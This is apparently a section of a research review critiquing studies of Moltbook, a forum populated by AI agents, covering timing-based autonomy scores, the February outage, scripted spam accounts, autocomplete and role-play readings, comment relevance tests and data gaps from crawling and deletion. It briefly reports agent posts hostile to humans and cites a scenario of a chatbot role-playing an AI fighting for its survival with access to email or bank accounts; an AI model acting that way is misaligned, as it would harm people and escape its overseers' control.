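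This agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. If it posts at half of them, it scores 0.71 and falls in the ambiguous group, and at one in ten it scores 0.95. Moltbook's checklist made posting optional, so an agent that followed it exactly, with no human involved, could easily fail to be labeled autonomous. Random skipping alone can't push the score above 1.0, so a human-influenced label requires more uneven intervals than skipping produces.

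An interruption can raise a regular agent's score above 1.0. Suppose a second agent posts exactly every four hours, and the forum then goes offline for 44 hours, as Li says it did in early February. With nine four-hour intervals and one 44-hour gap, the mean is 8 hours and the standard deviation is 12, so the agent scores 1.5. Li describes no step that removes the outage from the intervals. Without one, the agent would need 77 four-hour intervals, or nearly 13 days of posting, to bring its score back below 1.0. Li's 14-day window includes the outage, which leaves room for only about 73. Any agent that posted exactly every four hours on both sides of the gap would therefore count as human-influenced.

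The heartbeat also changed during the study. Li assumes an interval of at least four hours throughout, but Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the operator switched to 30 minutes on February 5, five days before Li's data end. An agent that posted every four hours for two days and then every half hour for one day would score 1.17, so it would also count as human-influenced, although it had only followed the forum's instructions.

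Lewis, who replied directly to Li's paper in August, lists several everyday causes of uneven timing in an agent's posts. Another account may mention the agent, the forum may limit how fast it can post, its owner may close the laptop, or the money for model calls may run out. Lewis accepts that even timing can prove an account is automated, but treats uneven timing as evidence of a person's involvement rather than proof.

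The forum's busiest accounts show that uneven timing can be a sign of automation. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient for the 100 most active accounts still running in early March, using posts and comments together. Of these, 99 were irregular, with scores well above 0.7. Yet the typical interval for each was under four minutes, and one account had performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret this as clear evidence of automation, because programs work in bursts and then sit idle. Their result doesn't directly contradict Li's, because Li's scores exclude comments. Li also dropped intervals under a second, which removed some of the best evidence of automation.

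Li's figures suggest that the share of accounts counted as autonomous depends heavily on the length of the window. After the forum came back, the share was 47.9% for February 3–6 and 39.3% for February 7–10, compared with 15.3% over the full two weeks. Part of the difference is probably statistical, because scores based on only a few intervals tend to be low. The rest is what we would expect if many regular agents were labeled "human-influenced" once their record included an interruption.

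### The February outage

Li had no accounts whose owners had revealed what they did, so the main check on the method was a natural experiment, an outside event that affects groups differently and lets researchers compare them. The security firm Wiz found the exposed database, which also showed that about 17,000 people were behind the claimed 1.5 million agents. The forum then went offline, cancelled every agent's key, and returned on February 3. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. Li concludes that people came back first and that the timing score had correctly identified them.

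The comparison is partly circular. If an account posted before the outage and again soon after, the outage counts as one of the intervals between its posts, which raises its irregularity score. Accounts that joined later have no such gap. Early returners would therefore look more irregular than other accounts even if owners had prompted none of the posts.

The 36.9% baseline is also out of date. In Li's first version, which covered ten days and required only three posts per account, 36.8% of accounts counted as human-influenced. That share rose to 54.8% in the second version, but the baseline and the test statistic for the restart stayed exactly the same. A gap between 87.7% and 54.8% would still be large, though the circularity could account for much of it.

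Li also explains the restart in two incompatible ways. Li writes in one passage that scheduled agents came back late because their owners first had to notice the outage and enter new keys, and in another that these agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the human operators did. Li treats both the early return of irregular accounts and the later jump in regular ones as support for the method. If every key had stopped working, every agent needed its owner's help, and the order of return mainly shows which owners were paying attention. An owner who promptly enters a new key may well not direct what the agent writes.

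The outage dates are also inconsistent. Li says the outage lasted about 44 hours, from 17:35 UTC on January 31 to 13:25 on February 3, but those times are 68 hours apart. Li's introduction gives the start as February 1, which would make the outage about 44 hours, so one date is probably a mistake. The mistaken date also set the boundary of the "before" period in the analysis.

Whichever start date is right, some posting seems to have continued during the outage. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around February 1–2, and Lewis quotes a post dated February 2 from a separate copy of the data. Li's own counts include 101 comments that day from four accounts. If the outage did stop the posting, it distorted the scores of regular agents, and if it didn't, the natural experiment is not the clean break that Li describes.

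The key reset may nevertheless have silenced some agents. In the Passau corpus, the largest group of agents to fall silent did so around February 1–2. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that these agents arrived in a burst of growth and didn't last, but the same pattern would appear if their owners never entered a new key.

### Content, ownership and the fading of human influence

Li's two other checks gave different results in the two versions. In the first version, Li found that the share of accounts whose owners had no followers on X rose from 18.3% among the most regular accounts to 28.5% among the most irregular. A score for promotional and other suspicious content doubled over the same range. Li argued that if timing reflected only random variation, it would have no systematic relation to content or ownership.

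In the second version, timing had no statistically significant association with either content or ownership (0.04 for each, on a scale from 0 to 1). Li now concluded that the three measures capture separate dimensions of human involvement. That may be true, but Li had treated agreement between the measures as support for the method in the first version and treated the lack of agreement as informative in the second, so the checks could not have failed. The content measure had also changed, because the language-model scoring used for the earlier result was not available for the larger dataset.

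The second version still reports one apparent link between timing and content. Li grouped posts by meaning and reports that irregular accounts dominated the spam groups. But the number of groups and the sizes given for individual groups are identical to those in the first version, which had 91,792 posts instead of 226,938, so these results appear to be carried over from it. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure, finishing in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

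The study's claim that human influence fades quickly in conversation has a different weakness. Li measured how text changed with depth in 267 threads where a reply had itself received a reply. In threads started by irregular accounts, average length fell from 119 words in the opening post to 65 in direct replies and 16 in replies to those, which Li converted into a "half-life" of 0.58 steps. For regular accounts, the averages were 67, 68 and 38 words. Li calculated a half-life of 0.72 steps for these threads, although average length did not fall between the opening post and the direct replies.

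These figures measure text length, and a short reply can follow an owner's instructions as closely as a long post. Replies are also shorter than opening posts on most forums. The comparison between the two kinds of thread also changed between versions. Threads by regular accounts averaged more comments than the other kind in the first version (24.8 against 21.8) but far fewer in the second (14.7 against 24.3).

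### Where the viral themes came from

The most widely quoted part of the study is about six themes that made Moltbook famous. For each, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest matching post or comment, looked up its author's timing score, and compared how common the theme was before the outage and after the restart.

| Theme | First poster's timing | Fall in share after restart | Li's verdict |
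|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the forum |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li emphasises that none of the themes began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the six first posters had a usable score, and 84.7% of all classifiable accounts fell outside the autonomous group, so four accounts picked at random would all fall outside it about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The first posters also wrote in launch week, so the outage would affect the scores of any who kept posting after it.

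In the first version, Li classified hostility to humans as a mixed theme. The verdict now rests on a rule added in the second version, which also counts a theme as human-seeded if its share fell by more than half after the restart, regardless of who started it. Li reasoned that content that depended on people would fade when they had to set up their agents again.

But a theme can fade for many reasons, including novelty wearing off and an influx of new accounts with other interests. Li reports that casual greetings and personal updates fell by 59.8% over a similar period, which is also a 2.5-fold drop, so the new rule would label them human-seeded too. It would also have labeled the "my human" theme, which fell further than the consciousness theme, if the forum's skill.md had not suggested that agents share how they had helped their human.

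It is unclear what Li traced, because the keywords were so broad. Li counted any mention of "existence" or "awareness" towards consciousness, and "humans are" towards hostility. The post that Li treats as the origin of the consciousness story, from 19:25 UTC on January 28, is about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it too sophisticated for "an untrained system" and more like careful human writing. But language models are trained, and they readily draw parallels between fields.

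Li doesn't name the author, but the description matches "Error Correction is Everywhere", a post by an agent called Dominus. Lewis examined the timing of Dominus's comments and found that on the same night it had posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, faster than anyone could type. Lewis concludes that such timing rules out human puppeteering, which goes too far, since a person could have chosen the topics or loaded the text into a script. Still, if Dominus did write the post Li describes, the account behind Li's leading example of human seeding was using software to post that night.

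Crustafarianism is a better candidate for a human idea. Its founding post announced that "63 Prophet seats remain", and Li takes the precise number and absurd tone as signs that a person was joking. The limited offer does resemble marketing, but a model could easily have written it if its owner asked for a funny religion or its persona file described it as a comedian. The record doesn't show whether either of these happened or a person wrote the post by hand.

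Reporters and other outsiders produced firmer evidence by tracing individual posts to particular people. As Li recounts, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots. Some led to people's marketing accounts, and others showed posts that did not exist on the forum. The Verge linked several prominent Moltbook accounts to people with something to promote. Such tracing identifies a person and a motive, which a timing score cannot do. But it covers only a handful of already famous posts, and forged screenshots are not in any corpus. It therefore explains much of Moltbook's reputation but provides little evidence about the millions of posts that nobody shared.

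### Four accounts with 131,399 comments

Li's most solid finding is that four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments Li had collected by February 5, or 32.4%. This finding doesn't rely on the coefficient of variation. Of the comments with readable timestamps, 99.8% came on February 5.

The accounts also behaved alike. Between 97% and 99% of the posts they commented on had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% for other commenters. They commented on average 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with the usual 2.4 hours. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart. Li takes this as proof that one person controlled all four with a script that worked through a list of posts.

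The four accounts almost certainly used scripts to comment at that volume. A single operator probably ran all four, but this is less certain, because separate scripts watching the same list of new posts could also comment within seconds of each other. But Li notes that the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, and that comments from two of the four accounts were no more similar to each other than comments from a single account. That could mean several operators, or one operator who varied the prompts.

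The four accounts' 32% share of comments is less certain than the count. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded 2.2 million comments on the busiest day between February 4 and 6, more than five times as many as Li had collected in total by February 5. If the busiest day was February 4 or 5, Li's collection missed most of the comments, and the four accounts wrote far less than a third of them.

Li also reports that the accounts' share fell to 0.5% after February 5 and attributes the drop to the forum's intervention. But Li stopped collecting every comment at that point and began to favour posts with at least 20 comments, so the change in method may explain some of the drop. Other high-volume accounts soon appeared. ClaudeOpenBot posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours, and FiverrClawOfficial posted 6,705, most often three seconds apart.

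These accounts are the clearest case of steering in the data, and "puppet" describes them well. But they only partly support the claim that owners steer the agents, because they flooded obscure posts with comments and started none of the six themes. Whoever ran them chose where the comments went and how fast, but software must have written nearly all of the text, since the accounts posted tens of thousands of comments in a day.

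## The case that the posts are mass-produced autocomplete

Even the people behind the spam accounts left nearly all of the writing to software. According to the autocomplete reading, the models' training data explains what they wrote. Language models learn by predicting the next word in a vast body of human text, which includes years of Reddit threads and decades of science fiction about thinking machines. A model placed on a site that resembles Reddit, and told that it is one AI agent among many, will therefore write what people have long imagined machines would write there.

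In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, Willison repeats his remark to the New York Times that most of what is on the forum is "complete slop." He said that one agent wonders whether it is conscious, and others reply and "play out science fiction scenarios they have seen in their training data". When the reporter checked whether the chatter had "intrigued" him, Willison suggested "entertained" instead, because he had seen the same thing in earlier projects. The Economist suggested that the agents may simply be mimicking the many social media exchanges in their training data. The Argument found it unsurprising that agents resemble Reddit users, given how much Reddit text they have to draw on.

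### Language models as role-players

The argument draws on *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. A language model continues text. In a chatbot, that text is typically a conversation between a person and a helpful assistant, and the model supplies the assistant's lines. Shanahan and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. An observer can say that the character wants or fears something, as readers do with characters in novels, without claiming that the model does.

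They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and keeps it in mind throughout the game, but a model may answer without having chosen one. Its answers fit together, and if the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If it generates that last answer again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. A model's character isn't fixed in advance either. The model could continue a text in many voices, and each new line narrows the range. Because the training data contain many stories about machines that wonder whether they are alive or resist being switched off, a model is likely to produce such a character when it continues a scene with an AI in it.

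On Moltbook, an agent's instructions and files influence what it posts. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inspected everything that OpenClaw gives the model for one agent, Corvus. The model received about 25,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions, tool descriptions, persona files and notes before any post from the forum. A typical 200-token post made up less than 0.8% of the total. The persona file included lines such as "You're becoming someone" and told the agent that it wakes up fresh each session with only its files as memory. Dube and colleagues argue that a model trained on human writing about death and forgetting will readily turn such premises into existential posts.

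This explains why agents might write about their own existence without prompting from an owner or another agent. The 0.8% figure is weaker evidence, because a text's share of the context window does not measure its influence. For example, a one-line question at the end of a long document can determine the whole answer.

Every output of a language model, including working computer code, is a prediction shaped by training, so calling the posts predictions can't show that they are empty. To support the autocomplete reading, researchers need to test whether the agents would have written much the same things whatever other agents had posted.

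### Duplicates and templates

The most striking textual evidence is repetition. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* found that 34.1% of messages in the forum's first three and a half days were exact duplicates. A complaint about drowning in words and burning GPUs appeared 2,623 times, an advertisement for a Trump-themed cryptocurrency 2,050 times, and a reply beginning "this hits different" 1,557 times. The paper attributes 16.1% of all messages to the seven most common templates, but its counts for them add up to 9,639, or about 7.5% of the 128,906 posts and comments.

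However, exact duplicates are poor evidence about language models. Models usually pick each word with some randomness, so the same model will tend to answer the same post differently each time. A thousand identical comments suggest a script that pastes stored text without using a model, like the scripts behind the high-volume accounts.

Scripts can also dominate the posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found that 62.8% of 2.19 million posts were token transactions, mostly a short line of code that claims cryptocurrency tokens for the account. An outside program reads the code and credits the tokens. On February 9, the busiest day, these transactions made up 96% of posts. They are mass-produced, but they are neither conversation nor a model's imitation of it, so any average that includes them is a poor measure of how agents talk.

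Near-copies would be better evidence that a model is reusing stock phrases. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* compared pairs of distinct messages, found that only 0.20% had more than half their words in common, and concluded that agents rarely paraphrase the templates. But there were roughly 85,000 distinct messages, so each had about 170 near-copies on average. A single group of about 3,800 similar messages could produce that figure. Near-copies were therefore fairly common, at least in some part of the forum, though a script that fills names into a template could also have written them.

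### Vocabulary and subject matter

Brach and colleagues counted 23.2 million words in the posts, but only 170,419 different ones. That gives a type-token ratio (different words divided by total words) of 0.007. They consider this extremely low even for a corpus of this size, and a sign of repetitive language. But the ratio falls as any collection grows, because writers keep reusing the same words. To reach 0.1, the posts would have needed 2.3 million different words, far more than any English dictionary lists.

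A fairer test is to calculate the ratio within each text and compare the results with human writing. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, March 2026) did this for five communities that exist under the same name on both Moltbook and Reddit (consciousness, philosophy, offmychest, technology and trading), using 73,899 texts from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit, all from the same two weeks. The average ratio for posts was 0.73 on both sites. For comments it was 0.86 on Moltbook and 0.88 on Reddit, a small gap that is probably due in part to Moltbook comments being longer (74 words against 45). By this measure, individual texts by agents are about as varied as those by people.

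A closer count also weakens the claim that agents mostly write about themselves. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* reports that 68.1% of distinct messages contained a word related to identity, but its list includes "think", "feel", "mind" and "being", so "I think bitcoin will fall" would count. Dube and colleagues sorted posts by topic and found that 21.3% were about AI agents' own identity, abilities or experiences, while 62.9% were about outside subjects. A fifth is still a large share, and agents did favour topics about themselves, which made up only 10.4% of the topic list.

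Comments fit the autocomplete reading better than posts do. Dube and colleagues classified 47.9% of 2.8 million comments as having little substance, compared with 4.7% of posts. The category combines social pleasantries, automated or promotional messages, and what they call default-mode completions, which nominally address the post but add nothing. Only the last group supports the autocomplete reading, because spam serves its owner's purpose and people exchange pleasantries too. Dube and colleagues raise the total to 62.3% by adding comments to which their software assigned no topic. That step is hard to justify, because a comment can be specific and still fit none of the topics the software found.

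### A flat tone that is not Reddit's

The tone of the posts supports this reading more firmly. Brach and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on the posts and labelled 66.6% neutral, 19.5% positive and 13.9% negative. Neutral posts were the most common kind in every major community. A second classifier labelled anger as the main emotion in only 63 posts. Goyal and colleagues counted words from standard lists and could compare the results with Reddit.

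| Average share of words in a text | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion, posts | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Anger, comments | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| "I", "me" and similar, posts | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Swearing, comments | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The differences persisted when Goyal and colleagues limited how much each author could contribute, so they did not come from just a few hyperactive accounts. A program trained on these and other textual features correctly identified which site a text came from 95.2% of the time.

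These results count against the simplest version of this reading, in which agents merely replay Reddit. If they did, they would swear, complain and talk about themselves far more than they do. Their prose is closer to a polite assistant's, probably because, as Brach and colleagues suggest, developers train models to be calm and cooperative after the models have learned from the web. If so, a Moltbook agent plays a character that combines a role from fiction, a forum user's habits and a chatbot's manners.

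Goyal and colleagues also compared how the two sites used the same words. For each community they chose 15 key terms, converted each use of a term into an embedding, and measured the distance between the average Moltbook use and the average Reddit use. The distance was largest in offmychest, where people confess and vent, at 0.345. In consciousness it was only 0.077, which Goyal and colleagues think is because models have read so much philosophy of mind. We would expect this pattern if the posts were autocomplete, since agents would come close to human usage where there is a large literature to learn from and diverge where people report their own lives. But trading was just as close, at 0.076, so a shared technical vocabulary may explain part of the pattern.

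Finer claims about emotion depend heavily on the classifier. Dube and colleagues report that fear accounts for 40.3% of non-neutral posts. Brach and colleagues found fear to be the main emotion in 258 posts, or about 0.4% of the non-neutral ones. The periods they studied overlap, but one classifier had seven categories and the other had 28, including curiosity, which took a large share. When Dube and colleagues read about 210 posts labeled as fear, only 6.2% concerned a concrete technical risk. The largest group, at 19.5%, expressed existential anxiety, which another classifier might well label as curiosity.

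### Whether the communities and agents all sound alike

Mass production should also make communities hard to tell apart. Goyal and colleagues trained a program to guess which of the five communities a text came from, and found that the Moltbook communities looked alike mostly because the same agents wrote in several of them. A third of the Moltbook agents wrote in more than one of the five, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. With all authors included, the program was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit. When the researchers kept only authors who wrote in a single community, accuracy rose to 80.2% on Moltbook and barely changed on Reddit, at 73.5%.

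The August comparison, *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, covers six months of Moltbook and six months of Reddit in 2008, when users could first create their own communities. It represents each community by the average embedding of up to 200 post titles. Moltbook's communities were somewhat closer together (average distance 0.615, against 0.662 on Reddit), and their post titles matched the community names less well (0.552 against 0.461, where higher is worse). This mismatch grew over time.

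This study covers a longer period than Goyal and colleagues did, but its comparison with Reddit is less even. Reddit in 2008 was largely a site for sharing links, so many of its titles described outside articles on many subjects. The study also did not repeat its comparison using only authors who posted in a single community, the step that reversed the earlier result. The drift away from community names is harder to explain by shared authors alone, and it suggests that many agents pay little attention to what a submolt is for.

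Individual agents are easier to recognise from their writing than people are. Goyal and colleagues sampled ten texts each from 50 of the most active authors on each site and trained a program to identify the author. It succeeded 80.0% of the time on Moltbook and 30.4% on Reddit. This counts against the idea that the agents all write in one generic voice, although very active accounts are often spam bots, and a bot that repeats a slogan is easy to identify. The result is also compatible with role-play, since different persona files should produce different characters.

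### Comparing each comment with random posts

None of these measures shows whether an agent's comment depends on the post above it. A varied, well-written comment could still be one that the agent would have left anywhere. Researchers can test this directly:

1. Measure how similar a comment is to the post it answers.
2. Measure how similar the same comment is to posts drawn at random, and take the average.
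3. Subtract the second figure from the first.

The subtraction matters because most Moltbook texts share some vocabulary. A comment about agents and memory will resemble thousands of posts that its author never saw. The subtraction leaves the similarity that is specific to the post being commented on.

In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) ran this test on about 50,000 comments from the forum's first three weeks, using ten random posts for each comment. They removed common words such as "the", then measured similarity by dividing the number of distinct words the comment and post shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If six distinct words remain in a comment and 20 in its post, and two of them are shared, the similarity is 2/24, or 0.083. If the comment's average similarity to the random posts is 0.004, its score is 0.083 − 0.004, or 0.079. "Great insight!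 Everyone follow and upvote!", a real example from the study, would score zero under almost any post.

In one study, 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with the post they replied to. The researchers called this "interaction theater", meaning that agents appear to hold a discussion but exchange little substance.

A comment can discuss a post in different words, so Shekkizhar and Earle repeated the test with embeddings. Of the 56% of comments that shared no words with their post, 29% were noticeably closer to it in meaning than to random posts. These make up about 16% of all comments. Together with the roughly 35% that passed the word test, about half of the comments showed some link to their post. That is better than the headline figure suggests, but still poor for a discussion forum.

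*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* ran a similar test and drew the opposite conclusion. It excluded token transactions and measured only embedding similarity, for 50,000 comments paired with their posts and for 50,000 random pairs. The real pairs averaged 0.182 and the random pairs 0.117. The paper concludes that agents are "demonstrably reading" what they respond to, and describes the result as on-topic, drive-by commentary.

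The two findings are compatible, because an average can rise while most comments remain generic. If generic comments scored 0.117, the same as random pairs, and responsive ones scored 0.30, the overall average would be 0.182 when just over a third of comments were responsive. The choice of posts may also matter, since Shekkizhar and Earle describe no step that removes token transactions, and hardly any comment could share vocabulary with a line of minting code.

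Neither study controlled for community topic. If an agent writes only about trading and comments only in a trading submolt, its comments will be closer to the posts there than to random posts from the whole forum, even if it reads none of them. Drawing the random posts from the same submolt and the same day would remove most of this effect and probably shrink the difference.

Shekkizhar and Earle's supporting evidence is mixed. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 2,000 comments, and it labelled 28% spam and 22% off-topic. These percentages don't represent the whole forum, because they deliberately drew three-quarters of the sample from comments that had failed the word test. They also report that by the 15th comment under a post, only 32.3% of the distinct words in a new comment are new to the discussion, and by the 30th only 9.7%. Some decline is inevitable, since earlier comments have already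 used many common English words. The later figures also come from unusual posts, because only about one in 20 had more than 24 comments, and those were the most likely to attract spam.

Replies to other comments were more specific. Only 27% had no words in common with the comment they answered, compared with 56% of comments made directly on posts. But these replies made up just 5% of all comments, and the agents that wrote them may differ from the rest.

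### What a human baseline would add

Human forums are formulaic too. People write "this", "same here" and "congratulations", and readers don't conclude that they skipped the post. Neither study ran the random-post test on Reddit, so we don't know how a human forum would score. Shekkizhar and Earle found that longer comments scored higher, and the Reddit comments that Goyal and colleagues collected were shorter than the Moltbook ones, so a human forum might score surprisingly low on the word test. Running the same test on both sites would show whether "theater" describes agents in particular or online comments in general.

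Even a high score would not rule out all of the autocomplete reading. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so an agent with a post about backups in its context window should write about backups. The test can refute the claim that agents would write the same thing regardless of what others had posted, and it comes close to doing so for perhaps half of the comments. It cannot show that an agent will remember the post or behave differently the next day.

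### Derived text can still affect its readers

Willison explains where the words come from, but the society reading is about what happens once other agents read them. Astral Codex Ten also considers both the causes and the effects of the posts. Shanahan and colleagues accept that a character can have real effects, since a chatbot playing an AI that fights for its survival could do serious harm if it had access to email or a bank account.

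Derived text can affect other agents too. On the public wikis that OpenAI's test agents edited, the ability to write short labels came from training, but the labels that newcomers copied originated on the wikis. On Moltbook, *isnad* may have a similarly mixed history. If later agents took the term from AI-Noon's comment, it was derived text that reflected an owner's influence and also became a social convention.

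## What scraping and deletion leave out

To find out whether *isnad* spread from AI-Noon's comment, a researcher needs a record of both that comment and the later ones. No Moltbook corpus is complete enough to guarantee this. Researchers collect posts through the forum's API, and some posts have disappeared by then. They then choose which dates to cover, which accounts to count and what to discard as spam. Some disagreements between studies of Moltbook probably come from these gaps and choices.

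### How a crawl loses data

The appendix to *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* describes a simple crawl. A program requests the 100 newest posts from the API. Each response includes a cursor marking where the list stopped, which the program uses to request the next 100 until no posts remain. The program then requests the comments, also 100 at a time, on every post listed as having at least one. Even then, the totals may not match. In the appendix's sample responses, the same post has 2,273 comments in one and 2,181 in another, perhaps because the two treat nested or deleted comments differently.

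Crawling was harder in February, when Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected data for *Let There Be Claws*. They could get at most 100 comments per post, and no replies to comments. When they asked the API to skip the first 100, it often returned comments they already had. Of the 18,553 posts listed as having comments, the researchers retrieved none for 1,006, because the post was gone or the request had failed.

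Some author names are also missing. In Li's data, 174,282 comments (39%) have a blank author field, and Li suspects automated commenting by the platform or an attempt to hide who was responsible. Price and colleagues traced the gaps in their own data to the API, which returned the author sometimes as a plain name, sometimes as a nested record and sometimes not at all. Their program wrote "unknown" whenever it couldn't find a name. The same problem could account for many of Li's blanks. De Marzo and colleagues found that 18.8% of posts in one of their crawls had no author identifier, but they recovered nearly all of the authors by matching names.

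A crawler that runs continuously can also fall behind. The Observatory Archive's program can collect at most 50 posts every two minutes, or 36,000 a day. That was enough in March and April, when the median day had 20,421 posts, but not on February 9, for which Gautam and colleagues report 371,085. They estimate that they captured fewer than 10% of that day's posts. However, they also plot 371,085 as the archive's own daily volume. If the plot is right, later passes must have recovered most of the missing posts.

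Li collected comments selectively after February 5 and ended up with 447,043, or 11.6% of the 3.86 million written in the two weeks the study covers. Zerhoudi and colleagues missed many nested replies on their first pass, then recrawled 7,243 large threads to their full depth. They removed the extra copies of 14,225 comments that the overlapping passes had stored more than once.

De Marzo and colleagues collected comments from large threads page by page, the largest with 113,707 stored comments, but they could guarantee completeness only for posts with fewer than 100 comments. They therefore limited their analysis of reply structure and timing to those posts, which excluded 0.49% of posts but about 62% of comments. Much of the excluded material is probably spam, since spam-flooded posts hold about half of all stored comments. Still, their finding that a post's longest reply chain has a median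 length of three describes mid-sized discussions and may not hold for the forum's largest ones.

Comparing corpora can reveal missing comments. Brach and colleagues aimed for near-complete coverage and stored 2.2 million comments from the first twelve days. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded 2.2 million on just one of those days. Unless agents wrote almost nothing on the other eleven days, the first corpus is missing a large share of the comments.

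The gap in posts is even wider. Price and colleagues report collecting all posts from January 28 to February 8 and have 20,040, while Brach and colleagues have 232,000 from almost the same period. Price and colleagues also found that the median account was active for only 2.48 minutes, measured from its first recorded action to its last. If their dataset is missing more than nine in ten posts, many accounts were probably active for much longer.

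### How missing comments affect reciprocity

Reciprocity, the share of directed links between agents that are returned, is especially sensitive to missing data. Agent A links to agent B by commenting on one of B's posts, and B returns the link by commenting on one of A's.

An incomplete crawl can make agents that answer one another fairly often look as if they hardly ever do. Suppose the full network has 10,000 links, of which 1,200 are returned, so reciprocity is 12%. If a crawler keeps each link independently with probability 1/4, about 2,500 remain. A link still counts as returned only if the link in the other direction also survives, so about 1,200 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 75 returned links remain. Measured reciprocity is then 75/2,500, or 3%. In general, if the crawler keeps each link with probability q, measured reciprocity is about q times the true value.

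Published reciprocity figures for Moltbook run from about 1% to 6%, but this example can't correct them because real crawls don't lose links at random. A link from A to B disappears only if the crawler misses every comment from A to B, so links between pairs that talk often are more likely to survive. If the crawler keeps a quarter of comments, a link based on five comments has a 76% chance of surviving (1 − 0.75⁵). Missing links can also make measured reciprocity too high if most of them were unreturned. For example, a limit of 100 comments per post removes links to the most popular authors, who may rarely reply to their many commenters.

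Some direct evidence suggests that missing comments make agents look less sociable. The Observatory Archive has at least one stored comment for only 23.8% of the posts listed as having comments. About 10% of the agents that posted in the archive also commented, compared with 23% in the *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* crawl, which has far more comments. That crawl also runs three and a half months longer, but relatively few new agents joined in that time, so better coverage probably explains much of the difference.

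Data missing from a corpus is also missing from studies that reuse it. Zhang and colleagues built their reply network from the archive's data for January 28 to February 5, but the archive only began collecting comments on February 2. Their network therefore probably contains few comments from the forum's first five days, when agents were supposedly forming tribes and institutions.

### Deletion as selection

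Comments are mostly missing for technical reasons, but moderators choose what to remove. Their choices matter most for rare content, such as posts hostile to people.

A hypothetical forum has 10,000 posts, of which 100 (1%) are hostile. It removes 80% of the hostile posts and 10% of the others before the crawler arrives. The corpus then contains 20 hostile posts and 8,910 others, so its hostile share is 0.22%, less than a quarter of the true figure. A researcher who has only the corpus can't tell this forum from one where only 0.22% of posts were hostile and none were deleted.

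Moderation can also make rare content look more common. If a forum removes 89% of a day's posts as spam but keeps every hostile post, a hostile share of 1% rises to about 9%.

*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compared two collections of Moltbook posts, the first made on February 9, during a flood of cryptocurrency posts. By the time of the second, 57,093 of the 93,171 posts in the first had disappeared, including 89% of those from February 9. The study attributes the removals to the platform and calls the moderation effective, since 86.8% of the removed posts matched its list of spam keywords. The other 7,524 may have been spam that the list missed, but anyone studying hostile or deceptive posts would want to read them.

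The study also reports that the platform removed 1.1% of posts from the period before February 7, which is probably too low. Its counts imply that 2,179 of the removed posts came from that period, and that the first collection contained at most 38,257 posts from it. At least 5.7% of the early posts in the first collection had therefore disappeared by the second. The 1.1% seems to come from dividing by all known posts from the period, but most of those appear only in the second collection and so could not have counted as removed. The 5.7% also excludes posts that the forum deleted before the first collection.

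These removals may also explain why two papers disagree about when the forum was busiest. Gautam and colleagues date the peak in posting to February 9, while Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a surge to 148,897 posts a day on February 11–12. A crawl made after the clean-up would have found few of the February 9 posts.

Some corpora include the forum's own moderation flags. The *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* crawl has the same fields for spam, deletion and verification as the Passau corpus. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a smaller, 30-day dataset, also includes the spam and deletion flags, and records when its crawler first and last saw each item. Mukherjee et al. treat the spam flags as noisy labels because moderation can be late, incomplete or biased. The Observatory Archive's published columns include neither spam nor deletion flags, and each new observation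 of a post overwrites the previous one.

A deletion flag is useful only if the API still returns the deleted post. When it doesn't, researchers have to estimate removals by recording posts soon after they appear, requesting them again later, and counting how many are gone. The count is a minimum because it misses posts removed before the first visit. If a forum takes down hostile posts within an hour, a daily crawler will miss nearly all of them, but checking every two minutes will catch most.

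Repeated visits don't show who removed a post. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Facebook posts around the US Capitol riot, faced the same problem and used how long posts lasted as a clue. Posts that page owners had deleted voluntarily were last seen after 7.3 days on average, compared with 2.7 days for all removed posts. Many removals also followed the same pattern across pages, with a sharp change 30 hours after posting, which suggested a common process at Facebook. Researchers could look for similar patterns on Moltbook.

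Li reported that the share of posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after the February outage. Moderation is another possible explanation for this, since the data would show the same fall if Moltbook had begun removing such posts more quickly after the restart. There is no direct evidence that it did, but Li's data can't rule it out.

### Launch weeks or eight months

A rate can also depend heavily on the dates studied. By Li's keyword count, about one post in 230 was hostile before the outage, compared with about one in 1,700 in the days after it. A study of launch week and a study of the following week could therefore report very different rates of hostility, even if both applied the same method correctly.

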